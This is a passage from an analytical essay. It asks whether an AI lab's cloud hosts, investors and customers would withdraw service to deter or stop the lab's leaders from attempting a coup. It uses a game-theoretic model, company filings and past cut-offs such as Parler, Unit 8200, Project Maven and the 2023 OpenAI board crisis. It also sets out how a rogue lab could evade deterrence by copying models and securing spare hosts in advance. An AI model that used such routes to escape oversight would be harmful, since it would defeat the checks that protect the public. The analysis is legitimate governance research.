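A host that knew about a coup would have little to fear from a lawsuit, since courts don't generally make companies help with crimes. A host that was only fairly sure would be in more difficulty, because if it were wrong, it would be the one in breach. Suppose wrongful withdrawal would cost it 30 in damages, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has misjudged the lab. The expected damages are 6. In the four-host game, this raises the loss from a seizure at which the last host will leave from 68 to 80. (Doubt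 about the evidence also makes leaving seem less useful, which would raise it further.)

If a contract let the host suspend service after an auditor reported a serious control failure, the host would not owe those damages, even if the lab turned out to be innocent. Nothing Anthropic or the hosts have published shows whether any contract includes such a clause.

### How the labs came to have several hosts

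Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it invested $1 billion in the company. In January 2025, as OpenAI announced its Stargate data centre project with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity. It kept a *right of first refusal*, which let it take on any new computing work before OpenAI could give the work to another provider.

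Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in an agreement under which OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which it expanded by $100 billion in February 2026. Microsoft still had the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to outside developers through its cloud. A revision in April 2026 ended that exclusivity, so OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company.

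OpenAI added other cloud hosts because it needed more machines than Microsoft wanted to build and could bargain better with several suppliers. But the change created a collective action problem. In the four-host game, a sole host would leave if L, its loss from a seizure, were above 20, while the last of four hosts would leave only if L were above 68.

Anthropic spread its business across competitors too. Amazon and Google both began financing it in 2023, and Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in November 2025. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing. The next month it signed with SpaceX. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for computing that began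 when demand for Anthropic's coding products surprised the company.

The SpaceX deal shows how quickly a competitor can supply a lab. The companies signed in May 2026, and the capacity was to build up over May and June at a reduced fee, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). The deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If each was at least as powerful as an H100, that was roughly a fifth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for all of OpenAI at the end of 2025. An emergency replacement on that scale within two months would help a lab that had a few weeks' warning, but it would not save one that had lost all its hosts overnight.

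The deal also shows how much a host can expand its business with a lab out of public view. By October the monthly fee at full delivery, under what was already SpaceX's biggest contract, had grown from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion. In the meantime, SpaceX's reports to investors referred to Anthropic only as "Customer B". As Cape Fear Advisors point out, the new terms became public when Anthropic filed its own S-1. In Stigler's theory of cartels, members most need to detect each other's secret sales, and SpaceX's competitors could not have learned of this expansion from its filings.

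### What a shortage of computing changes

Computing capacity was scarce throughout 2026. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙玥's account of Oracle's September results call, reports that 97.9 percent of the company's AI chips were in use. A host with so few idle chips can't take over much of the business another host gives up.

Scarcity also makes it cheaper for a host to drop a lab, because it can sell the freed capacity to another customer. Oracle told analysts that every AI chip whose contract had expired that quarter had been renewed or resold at a 20 percent higher price, though most of the chips were at least four years old. SpaceX wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX was explaining why it didn't need to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to play down its dependence on them,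 but Oracle's renewals support the claim.

Suppose a host that leaves recovers 8 of the 10 it earned from the lab, and the remaining hosts are so full that each gains only 2 when a rival leaves, instead of 8. The last host then earns 16 by staying and 8 by leaving, so it leaves once L is above 16, compared with 68 in the original game. The hosts as a group prefer to withdraw together once L is above 4, compared with 20.

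However, a lab that had lost most of its hosts would bid up the price of the remaining capacity. If higher prices brought the gain from each departure back to 8, the last host would need an L above 52. Resale prices would probably also fall if several hosts put a large lab's worth of machines on the market at once.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. SpaceX's revenue from Customer B that quarter was about the same. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic, so most of the short-term computing probably came from a single competitor with spare capacity. For comparison, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $4.1 billion a quarter. A lab with enough money can evidently buy a lot of computing at short notice, provided that at least one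 large owner is willing to sell.

Some chips are poor substitutes for others. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google, and manages them as "a single, fungible pool", according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. This lets it move work to other hosts when it loses one. But if Amazon withdrew, Anthropic would lose its supply of Amazon's Trainium chips and would have to run work tuned for them on chips that the other hosts had already allocated. Amazon might also struggle to resell its freed capacity, because fewer customers have software ready for Trainium than for Nvidia's chips. Oracle and SpaceX, which rent out mostly Nvidia chips, would find reselling easier.

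A host with a campus large enough to train frontier models might be able to stop a lab from training its next model by itself, even if it couldn't stop the lab from running its current one. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips with very fast connections between them. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, by September 2026, and it says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there. Small amounts of spare capacity in dozens of data centres could keep existing models running for customers, or for a lab's leaders, but would be a poor replacement for Abilene in training a new one.

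Labs may come to depend less on cloud hosts. Anthropic is moving from renting cloud services towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to KSL. A lab that controls its own chips still needs electricity and a building, but no cloud host can switch off its machines.

### How much each host depends on a lab

Oracle depends on OpenAI much more than the larger cloud companies do. If their $300 billion contract lasts about five years, it is worth $60 billion a year, two thirds of the $90 billion or more that Oracle expects in total revenue this financial year. The contract would also have made up more than half of Oracle's *backlog*, the services customers have signed for but not yet received, which was $523 billion at the end of November 2025.

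Oracle is also spending heavily to serve those customers. It expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion this year, about as much as its revenue, although it has begun to sign contracts under which customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware. If it dropped OpenAI, it would have to find new customers for whole campuses while still paying for them. The shortage would make that easier, but another customer as large as OpenAI would probably be a competing lab.

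Microsoft also has a large backlog from OpenAI, but it has far more other business to fall back on. OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the backlog in January 2026, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows that the total backlog had reached $677 billion by the end of September. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of its revenue and more than it earned from either Xbox or search and advertising.

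Google, Microsoft and Amazon depend much less on Anthropic than SpaceX and Nscale do. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that Anthropic's yearly commitments equalled 4.1 percent of revenue for Google's parent company, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon, but 63 percent for SpaceX. Customer B had already provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. For Nscale, a small data centre company, the yearly commitment was about 23 times its revenue, so it could hardly survive withdrawing.

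### Hosts that are also investors and competitors

The supply contracts show only part of what Amazon, Google and Microsoft would gain or lose by withdrawing. All three own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell Claude through their own clouds, buy its models for their own use and build AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

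Amazon has the most at stake as an investor. It valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. If Amazon's withdrawal cut the holding's value by a tenth, it would lose about $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. Amazon might lose much of this anyway once news of the attempt got out, but it would still have a reason to hope the news was wrong and to keep the lab going while it found out.

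Competition, by contrast, can make a host more willing to withdraw. If a lab collapses, some of its customers will move to Google's Gemini models, or to models that Microsoft and Amazon offer. If this business is worth 15 to the last host in the four-host game, that host leaves when L is above 38 instead of 68. Google may therefore be more willing to see a lab fail than Oracle, which has no frontier model of its own.

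The three companies also distribute Claude, and Anthropic pays them fees on nearly half of its sales. If they removed Claude from their clouds, customers could in principle buy directly from Anthropic, which has its own contracts with those customers. But many large organisations buy software through a cloud account that their security and purchasing departments have already approved, and setting up a new supplier would take time. The three distributors could therefore interrupt a large part of the lab's sales without persuading thousands of customers to act.

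### Investors with few votes

Broccardo and colleagues found that shareholders who dislike a company's conduct often do better to vote than to sell. At Anthropic, outside shareholders could not outvote the founders on most matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Class F share that gives the seven founders a combined 50.1 percent of the votes on those matters. The strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. Class N shares generally become voting shares if a partner sells them to an outsider, but the new owner would still be in the minority.

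Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than its founders, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. In an attempted seizure, the trust might be able to appoint a board that would dismiss the chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is therefore a better check on one rogue executive than on a group of founders with loyal staff.

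Anthropic has enough cash to keep operating for some time if investors refuse to provide more. Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion in October. Its third-quarter costs were about $17.5 billion, including at least $2.0 billion in non-cash expenses. At that rate, it could lose every customer and still pay its bills for about two years. The money would run out sooner than that because large computing commitments are still to come, but it would probably last long enough for an attempted coup to succeed or fail.

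Anthropic can also raise money by selling shares to the public. In November 2026 it filed a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Cape Fear Advisors, though it receives nothing for the shares that existing holders sell in the offering. Shareholders who sell later won't take money out of Anthropic. But the listing should help partners by making a large host's departure public soon after it happens, because a listed company must announce within four business days that a contract on which it substantially depends has ended.

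Of Anthropic's investors, Google and Amazon have the most money left to withhold. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030 and Amazon up to $15 billion. According to Zinner, Google's money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Amazon's becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The published conditions concern business performance, so a coup would not necessarily release either company from its promise. But if many customers left, Anthropic might miss the revenue targets, which would give Google a contractual reason to defer its payments.

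### Customers who can leave at once

Customers are freer to leave than any other partner. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can cut their usage or end the contract with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the $17.0 billion in sales Anthropic made over the next three months. The company is trying to change this by offering discounts to customers who sign for several years and commit to a minimum.

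At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year. More than 1,900 of them had passed $1 million, and about 250 had passed $10 million. These counts don't show how much the largest customers spend, so a handful of them could account for a big share of revenue. If they do, a withdrawal would be easier to organise than the number of customers suggests.

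Some customers can switch labs much more easily than others. A company that uses a model to summarise documents can often move to another lab's model by changing a few lines of code and repeating its tests. Many businesses already pay for several models, and the big cloud providers sell models from competing labs. A company whose AI agents write software or handle its accounts has more to rebuild, including the instructions, permissions and safety checks it designed around how one model behaves.

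Recent figures suggest that customers shift their spending when alternatives improve. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47 percent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to competing models that had become relatively better. But it is much easier for customers to switch to a product that benefits them than to give up the best one on principle. If a rogue lab had a large lead, self-interest would keep its customers from leaving.

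### Where each partner fits in the four-host game

A single customer's decision has almost no effect on whether a seizure succeeds. Suppose Anthropic's 11,900 larger customers could together lower the chance of success by 0.5, as the four hosts can, and each contributed equally. A customer that gets a benefit of 10 from the model would leave on its own only if L were above 238,000. Customers therefore face a severe prisoner's dilemma if their reason for leaving is to prevent the seizure. They are more likely to leave for a selfish reason, such as fear that the service will stop working, and those departures can start a run.

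Most investors couldn't really take part in a withdrawal, because the lab already has their money. The $35 billion that Google and Amazon may still provide is equal to about a quarter of Anthropic's cash in October, so neither investor could stop the lab just by withholding its share. Lenders and new shareholders would matter more to a lab with less cash.

The filings allow an estimate of L for the hosts. In the game, a host's income from the lab is 10, so if a lab provides 10 percent of a host's revenue and the host expects to lose its whole business in a seizure, L is 100. The table applies this calculation to each contract. Revenue is a crude measure of what a business is worth, but the differences between the hosts are large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off.

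| Rogue lab | Host | Lab's yearly payments as a share of host's revenue | L if the host would lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 1.5% | 667 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | 2.1% | 476 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 2.5% | 400 |
| Anthropic | Google | 4.1% | 244 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 11% | 91 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | 63% | 16 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 67% | 15 |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google would all be willing to drop Anthropic. Each has an L above 176, the point at which a host leaves even if it has no idea how many of its rivals will. Microsoft's L for OpenAI is 91, so it would leave OpenAI if the other hosts had already gone, but it might not go first.

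Oracle and SpaceX each have an L below 20, so they would prefer that every host stayed, even though they expect a successful seizure to destroy them. Losing the lab would cost them about two thirds of their revenue for certain, which is worse for them than a higher risk of losing everything. The lab's share of Oracle's revenue would be smaller if Oracle's other business grew as the contract built up. But even if that share were a quarter, Oracle's L would be 40, in the middle of the prisoner's dilemma range.

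These results depend on how much a host thinks it would lose. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google expected to lose only a tenth of their business in a seizure by Anthropic's leaders, L would be 67 for Amazon, 48 for Microsoft and 24 for Google, and all three would be in the prisoner's dilemma. A shortage of computing could end the dilemma, because with easy resale and little room for backfilling, the last host leaves once L is above 16, as it is for all three.

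That leaves SpaceX as the most likely host to keep a rogue Anthropic running. Anthropic will pay it $3.1 billion a month at the full rate. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about $12 billion on all its computing in the first half of 2026, or $2 billion a month. SpaceX's machines cost more for the same work, so comparing the two sums overstates its capacity, but it could probably supply a large part of what Anthropic was using that spring. SpaceX might still want the machines for itself. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* quotes Elon Musk as saying he had warned Anthropic that "we might need it back" if computing became very scarce. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and its wish to train its own models may be a more dependable reason for it to leave than any harm it would suffer from a seizure of power.

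## Cases in which technology companies withdrew service

According to the estimates from the filings, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each be willing to drop a rogue Anthropic. Their past conduct provides a rough check on this, because all three have been pressured to stop serving a controversial customer.

### Parler, January 2021

Parler was a lightly moderated social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the November 2020 election it grew from 4.5 million to 10 million members in one week, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. Some of its users discussed plans for the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and others glorified it afterwards.

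Google removed Parler from its app store on 8 January and Apple did the same the next day. Amazon, which hosted the site, switched it off late on 10 January. The app stores' decisions mainly kept out new users, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described Amazon's as "effectively turning off the lights". John Matze, Parler's chief executive, said that its text-message services, email providers and lawyers also dropped it, all on the same day.

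Amazon said it had warned Parler several times about violent posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot* (2021). So Parler had weeks to notice that Amazon objected to the posts, but only about a day's notice of the cut-off. Matze expected rebuilding to take up to a week. He later told a court that at least six very large hosting companies had turned Parler down.

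Those refusals are the best evidence in any of these cases that big hosts will decline to take on a customer another host has dropped. But the hosts gave up little revenue by refusing, since Parler would have been a tiny customer for any of them. Apple and Google had even less reason to hesitate to remove the app. An iPhone owner can't install apps from Google's store, so neither company could take over business that the other gave up.

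Snopes' *Is Parler Being Supported by a Russian Company?* (2021) confirmed that Parler partly returned in January with technical support from a Russian company. The social network itself came back on 15 February, after 36 days, and SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) noted that its older posts were missing. The new host was SkySilk, a small cloud company that appeared to be using a data centre in Los Angeles, according to Data Center Dynamics. Its chief executive said that SkySilk didn't condone hate but "advocates the right to private judgment" (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). If that was the real motive, SkySilk was closer to a black knight than a sanctions buster. By then, in the words of The New York Times (2021), the ban had made Parler a cause célèbre among conservatives,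 which probably made such a host easier to find.

Apple and Google kept Parler out of their app stores for longer. Apple let it back in May 2021, after Parler agreed to hide some posts from iPhone users, and Google did so in September 2022.

Parler also sued Amazon. It argued that Amazon had to give it 30 days to fix the problem and had conspired with Twitter to destroy a competitor, in breach of the Sherman Act. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, finding that the contract probably allowed an immediate suspension and that the evidence of a conspiracy was very weak. A host that acts alone under its standard terms therefore seems fairly safe in court, although a large lab's contract may differ.

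### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, had been using Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to hold a whole population's calls. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

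Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September, 50 days after the report, its president told staff that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025) added in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The decision stopped one use of Microsoft's machines, but the ministry remained a customer and kept most of its other services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists software, cloud storage and computing, and AI translation among the services it still supplies.

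By then the recordings had apparently gone. As much as 8,000 terabytes seems to have left the Netherlands within days of the first report, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. A large data centre could easily move that much in a week, which takes a steady 106 gigabits a second. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing, according to Fabian, in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. Another official told the Associated Press that there would be "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials would probably say this even if it were false, but their claims are consistent with the reports that the data left early.

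The same Associated Press report, carried by SecurityWeek, says Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. So it is possible that Microsoft kept providing the service it had withdrawn, under a different subscription.

Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to questions about the plan, and nobody has confirmed it since. Microsoft's summary mentions a planned move to a competing cloud but cites only press reports for it.

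A later leak suggests that Amazon was already a supplier. In early 2024 an Israeli military department told Amazon that it was uploading 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for facial recognition, according to documents described in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. If this is true, the military had an account with a competitor well over a year before Microsoft acted, though it doesn't show where the phone calls went. Amazon's cloud business responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its machines. A host in that position could take over a rogue lab's work without knowing what it was for.

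Microsoft also had trouble seeing what was happening on its own servers. It doesn't read customers' data in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers worked from financial records, internal documents and emails. The Decoder points out that nobody examined the contents of the stored files. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that the company couldn't have obtained itself. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence of misuse. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) attributes that finding partly to staff in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, who were the least forthcoming with the reviewers despite knowing the most.

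This weakens premise 2 of the deterrence argument, that partners would learn of an attempt in time. A host can see how much computing a lab uses, but it would probably have to learn the lab's plans from a journalist or a defector. The host's employees who work most closely with the lab may be the last to report an attempt.

Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* recounts that employees protested for months, and some occupied Smith's office, before the company acted. IHRB, which works on business and human rights, credits outside journalism and the legal review rather than the protests. It adds that keeping the data in Europe had exposed Microsoft to European privacy law. This gave the company a selfish reason to stop, so the case is weaker evidence that hosts will act on principle.

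### Google and Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and objects in drone footage with machine learning. Google supplied some of the software. After this became public in March 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Google decided within three months, but the Pentagon then had about nine more months to find other suppliers.

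Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the military, took over much of the work. Microsoft and Amazon also worked on the programme. There is no public sign that Google's departure delayed the programme. According to IHRB, Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, now scans satellite and drone feeds, flags possible targets and suggests weapons to use against them.

Google's contract was reportedly worth as little as $9 million, although internal emails showed that executives hoped for up to $250 million a year. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Much of the increase came from growth in the programme, so Google gave up far less than that in 2018. But the company that took over the work was able to benefit from that growth, and a host thinking of dropping a young AI lab would worry that a rival would benefit in the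 same way.

Google has since returned to military work. In 2025 it removed a promise not to build AI for weapons from its published principles. A group of Google DeepMind employees resigned in 2026 over the sale of AI for military use, and others were preparing to leave, according to וולמן (2026), in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*. They said staff were afraid to object because it might hurt their careers. The employees who made Google withdraw in 2018 had much more influence, so staff may now have less power over a host than that case suggests.

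### Project Nimbus, a contract that rules out withdrawal

Israel seems to have tried to prevent a withdrawal before anyone threatened one. In 2021 it awarded Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for cloud services to its government and military, to Amazon and Google. Microsoft, Oracle and IBM lost the bidding, and Microsoft and Oracle went to court to try to delay the announcement (Orbach 2021, *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*). The four companies that would be a rogue lab's main hosts, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, therefore all wanted Israel as a customer.

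The contract forbids Amazon and Google from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, according to leaked finance ministry documents described in a +972 Magazine article that The Wire republished. A company that cut Israel off would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Officials had worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push the companies to withdraw.

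Neither company has confirmed these terms. Google says that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern the contract, but The Intercept (2024) saw documents showing that Nimbus runs on an "adjusted" version drafted with the Israeli government. A lawyer who read parts of an internal Google report for The Intercept (2025) said that Google would have limited ability to spot abuses or act on them. When reporters asked in 2021 whether the companies could shut down services, Zviel Ganz, a finance ministry lawyer, replied that "according to the tender requirements, the answer is no", as Communications Today reported. He added that the companies couldn't refuse to serve particular government bodies either.

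The leaked documents also describe how a company must warn Israel if a foreign court makes it hand over Israeli data and forbids it to say so. The company must send Israel a small payment within 24 hours, and the amount indicates the country by its dialling code, with 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). A company that can't reveal even the country pays 100,000 shekels. Amazon said it has no process for getting around confidentiality orders, and Google denied evading the law. Under a similar clause, a lab could learn that it was under investigation while its host was still legally barred from telling it.

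No company has withdrawn from Nimbus, so no host has had to replace another and Israel has lost no service. But the bidding may have determined which companies were free to leave. Amazon and Google reportedly won partly because they accepted conditions that limit withdrawal, whereas Microsoft, which serves the Israeli military under separate contracts, was able to disable some services in 2025. If hosts compete for a customer that insists on such conditions, the contract goes to a host that gives up the right to withdraw.

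The penalties could make a large difference in the four-host game. A 20 percent chance of owing 30 in damages raised the last host's threshold from 68 to 80. If the contract makes every withdrawal a breach, the host expects to pay the full 30, so L has to be above 128.

While computing is scarce, a lab would find it harder than Israel did to get these terms, because hosts can choose among customers. Even if a lab got them, a host that was sure the lab was attempting a coup would have little to fear from a court for withdrawing service, as with any other contract.

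### OpenAI, November 2023

A lab's partners acted fastest when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company. Its directors had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors, and were the main check on Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details.

Investors began pressing for Sam Altman's return to OpenAI that weekend, and some considered suing. Late on Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all OpenAI employees. OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's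 return late on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

If OpenAI's board is treated as the target, it held out for about four days, and threats alone were enough to make it give in. The threats were credible partly because Microsoft had already offered to hire OpenAI's staff. This made the staff's decision a nearly riskless assurance game, since anyone who signed the letter threatening to resign had a job whether or not the board gave in.

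Most of the people involved had financial reasons to back Altman, and none of them stood to gain if the others abandoned him. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it reportedly as computing, so it also controlled the machines that the company would have needed to continue under the board.

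Nobody accused Altman of trying to seize power, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct hadn't required his removal. Partners who backed him may have thought the board was wrong. But they decided within days, without knowing the board's reasons, and the value of their investment seemed to depend on him. If a board dismissed the leader of a rogue lab and couldn't publish its evidence, the partners might well back that leader too.

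### Why Parler went dark and the others didn't

| Case | Size of target | Public outrage | Warning | Substitutes | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | Small company | Intense and immediate | About a day's notice, after weeks of complaints | Large hosts refused and a small one accepted | 36 days offline |
| Unit 8200 | Military agency with thousands of terabytes | Months of protest, then press reports | 50 days from exposure | Backups, other subscriptions and reportedly Amazon | None, according to officials |
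| Project Maven | Pentagon programme | Strong inside Google | About nine months | Palantir and others | None known |
| Project Nimbus | Whole government | Repeated staff protests | Contract forbids withdrawal | Two hosts already in place | No withdrawal |
| OpenAI's board | A few directors | Mostly against the board | Two or three days of threats | Microsoft offered jobs to the staff | Board gave way in four days |

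Parler, the smallest customer, suffered the longest interruption, although it had the least work to move. This is probably largely because it had only a day's warning, while Unit 8200 and the Pentagon had weeks or months to prepare. Outrage also mattered, because it pushed Amazon to act quickly and kept the other large hosts from stepping in. There are too few cases to separate the two effects. States also have more money, more suppliers and more power to retaliate than a social network does.

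An attempted coup by an AI lab might provoke even more outrage than Parler did, at least among people who agreed that it was a coup. But the lab would have much more warning than Parler had, because its leaders would choose the date of the attempt. They could copy their models, sign a contract with a second host and secure extra computing capacity months before their partners knew anything was wrong. Even a host that responded within an hour would be too late to prevent these preparations.

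### The withdrawals that nobody hears about

Journalists, employees or courts brought these cases to light, so the cases are a poor sample of what hosts do. Suppose hosts have 100 customers who seriously misuse their services, and the press exposes ten of them. The hosts drop five of those ten, and five of the other 90. A newspaper reader would think that hosts drop half of such customers, when they actually drop one in ten.

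The public cases could also understate how often hosts withdraw. A host can decline to renew a contract, delay new capacity or raise its price until the customer leaves, and neither side has much reason to announce it. If the hosts in the example had quietly dropped 80 of the 90 unexposed customers, the true figure would be 85 percent. Unless we know how common quiet exits are, we cannot tell whether the public cases overstate or understate hosts' willingness to withdraw.

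Failed attempts at joint withdrawal are probably the hardest to find. If one host asks a rival to join it in dropping a customer and the rival refuses, both have good reason not to record the exchange, since the request itself could interest an antitrust agency. None of the five cases includes a known agreement between competing hosts to withdraw together. Such agreements could be rare, or lawyers could be preventing companies from putting them in writing.

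### Why a lab would be harder to rehouse

Parler could return through a company as small as SkySilk because a social network runs on ordinary servers, which are easy to rent. Unit 8200 mainly needed storage for its recordings. A frontier lab, however, needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies own that many.

Spread evenly over its first seven years, the Nimbus contract comes to about $14 million a month, shared between two hosts. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX more than 60 times as much, about $920 million a month, for AI data centre capacity, according to *920 מיליון דולר בחודש* (הרשלג, 2026). The Google deal is also a sign of how scarce the chips are. If one of the world's largest hosts has to rent machines from a competitor, it can't have much room for a lab that another host has just dropped.

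The lab's models would be easy to move. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. It would reach a new host in under three minutes at the speed needed to move Unit 8200's recordings in a week. But the model would be of little use until the lab had enough chips to run it.

Moving the software that surrounds the models could take much longer. Globes reported in *Israeli ministries slow to adopt AWS, Google cloud services* that most Israeli ministries were still using Microsoft thirty months after Amazon and Google won the Nimbus contract. Unlike the ministries, a lab would be in a hurry, and labs that already run on several clouds have done much of this work in advance.

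But a lab attempting a coup wouldn't need to replace everything it had lost. Parler was worth little without its millions of users, whereas a rogue lab could stop serving the public and use its remaining chips for its leaders' purposes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers use 60 percent of a lab's capacity and the coup attempt needs half of the rest. A host supplying a fifth of the lab's former capacity could then sustain the attempt, though the lab would lose its income from customers.

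## Anthropic's blacklisting by the Pentagon in 2026

Hosts had cut off a social network and part of a military agency's service, but never a frontier lab. In February 2026 the American government told every company that supplies its armed forces, including all four main hosts, to stop dealing with Anthropic. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Although Anthropic had not tried to seize power, this case comes closest to testing a lab's partners, because the actual companies had to decide within days whether to keep dealing with it.

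### From the ultimatum to the appeals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out these facts and those of the following weeks.

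On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's executives. He called their concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, and stop it from working with the Pentagon or anyone affiliated with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

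| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase them out. Hegseth bars military contractors from all business with Anthropic. |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes two narrower formal designations. Anthropic receives notice the next day. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California over one designation and in Washington, DC, over the other. |
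| 26 March | Lin blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation while her case continues. |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refuses to suspend the other designation. |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the measures before her were unlawful. |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |

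The Washington case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

### What the orders could forbid

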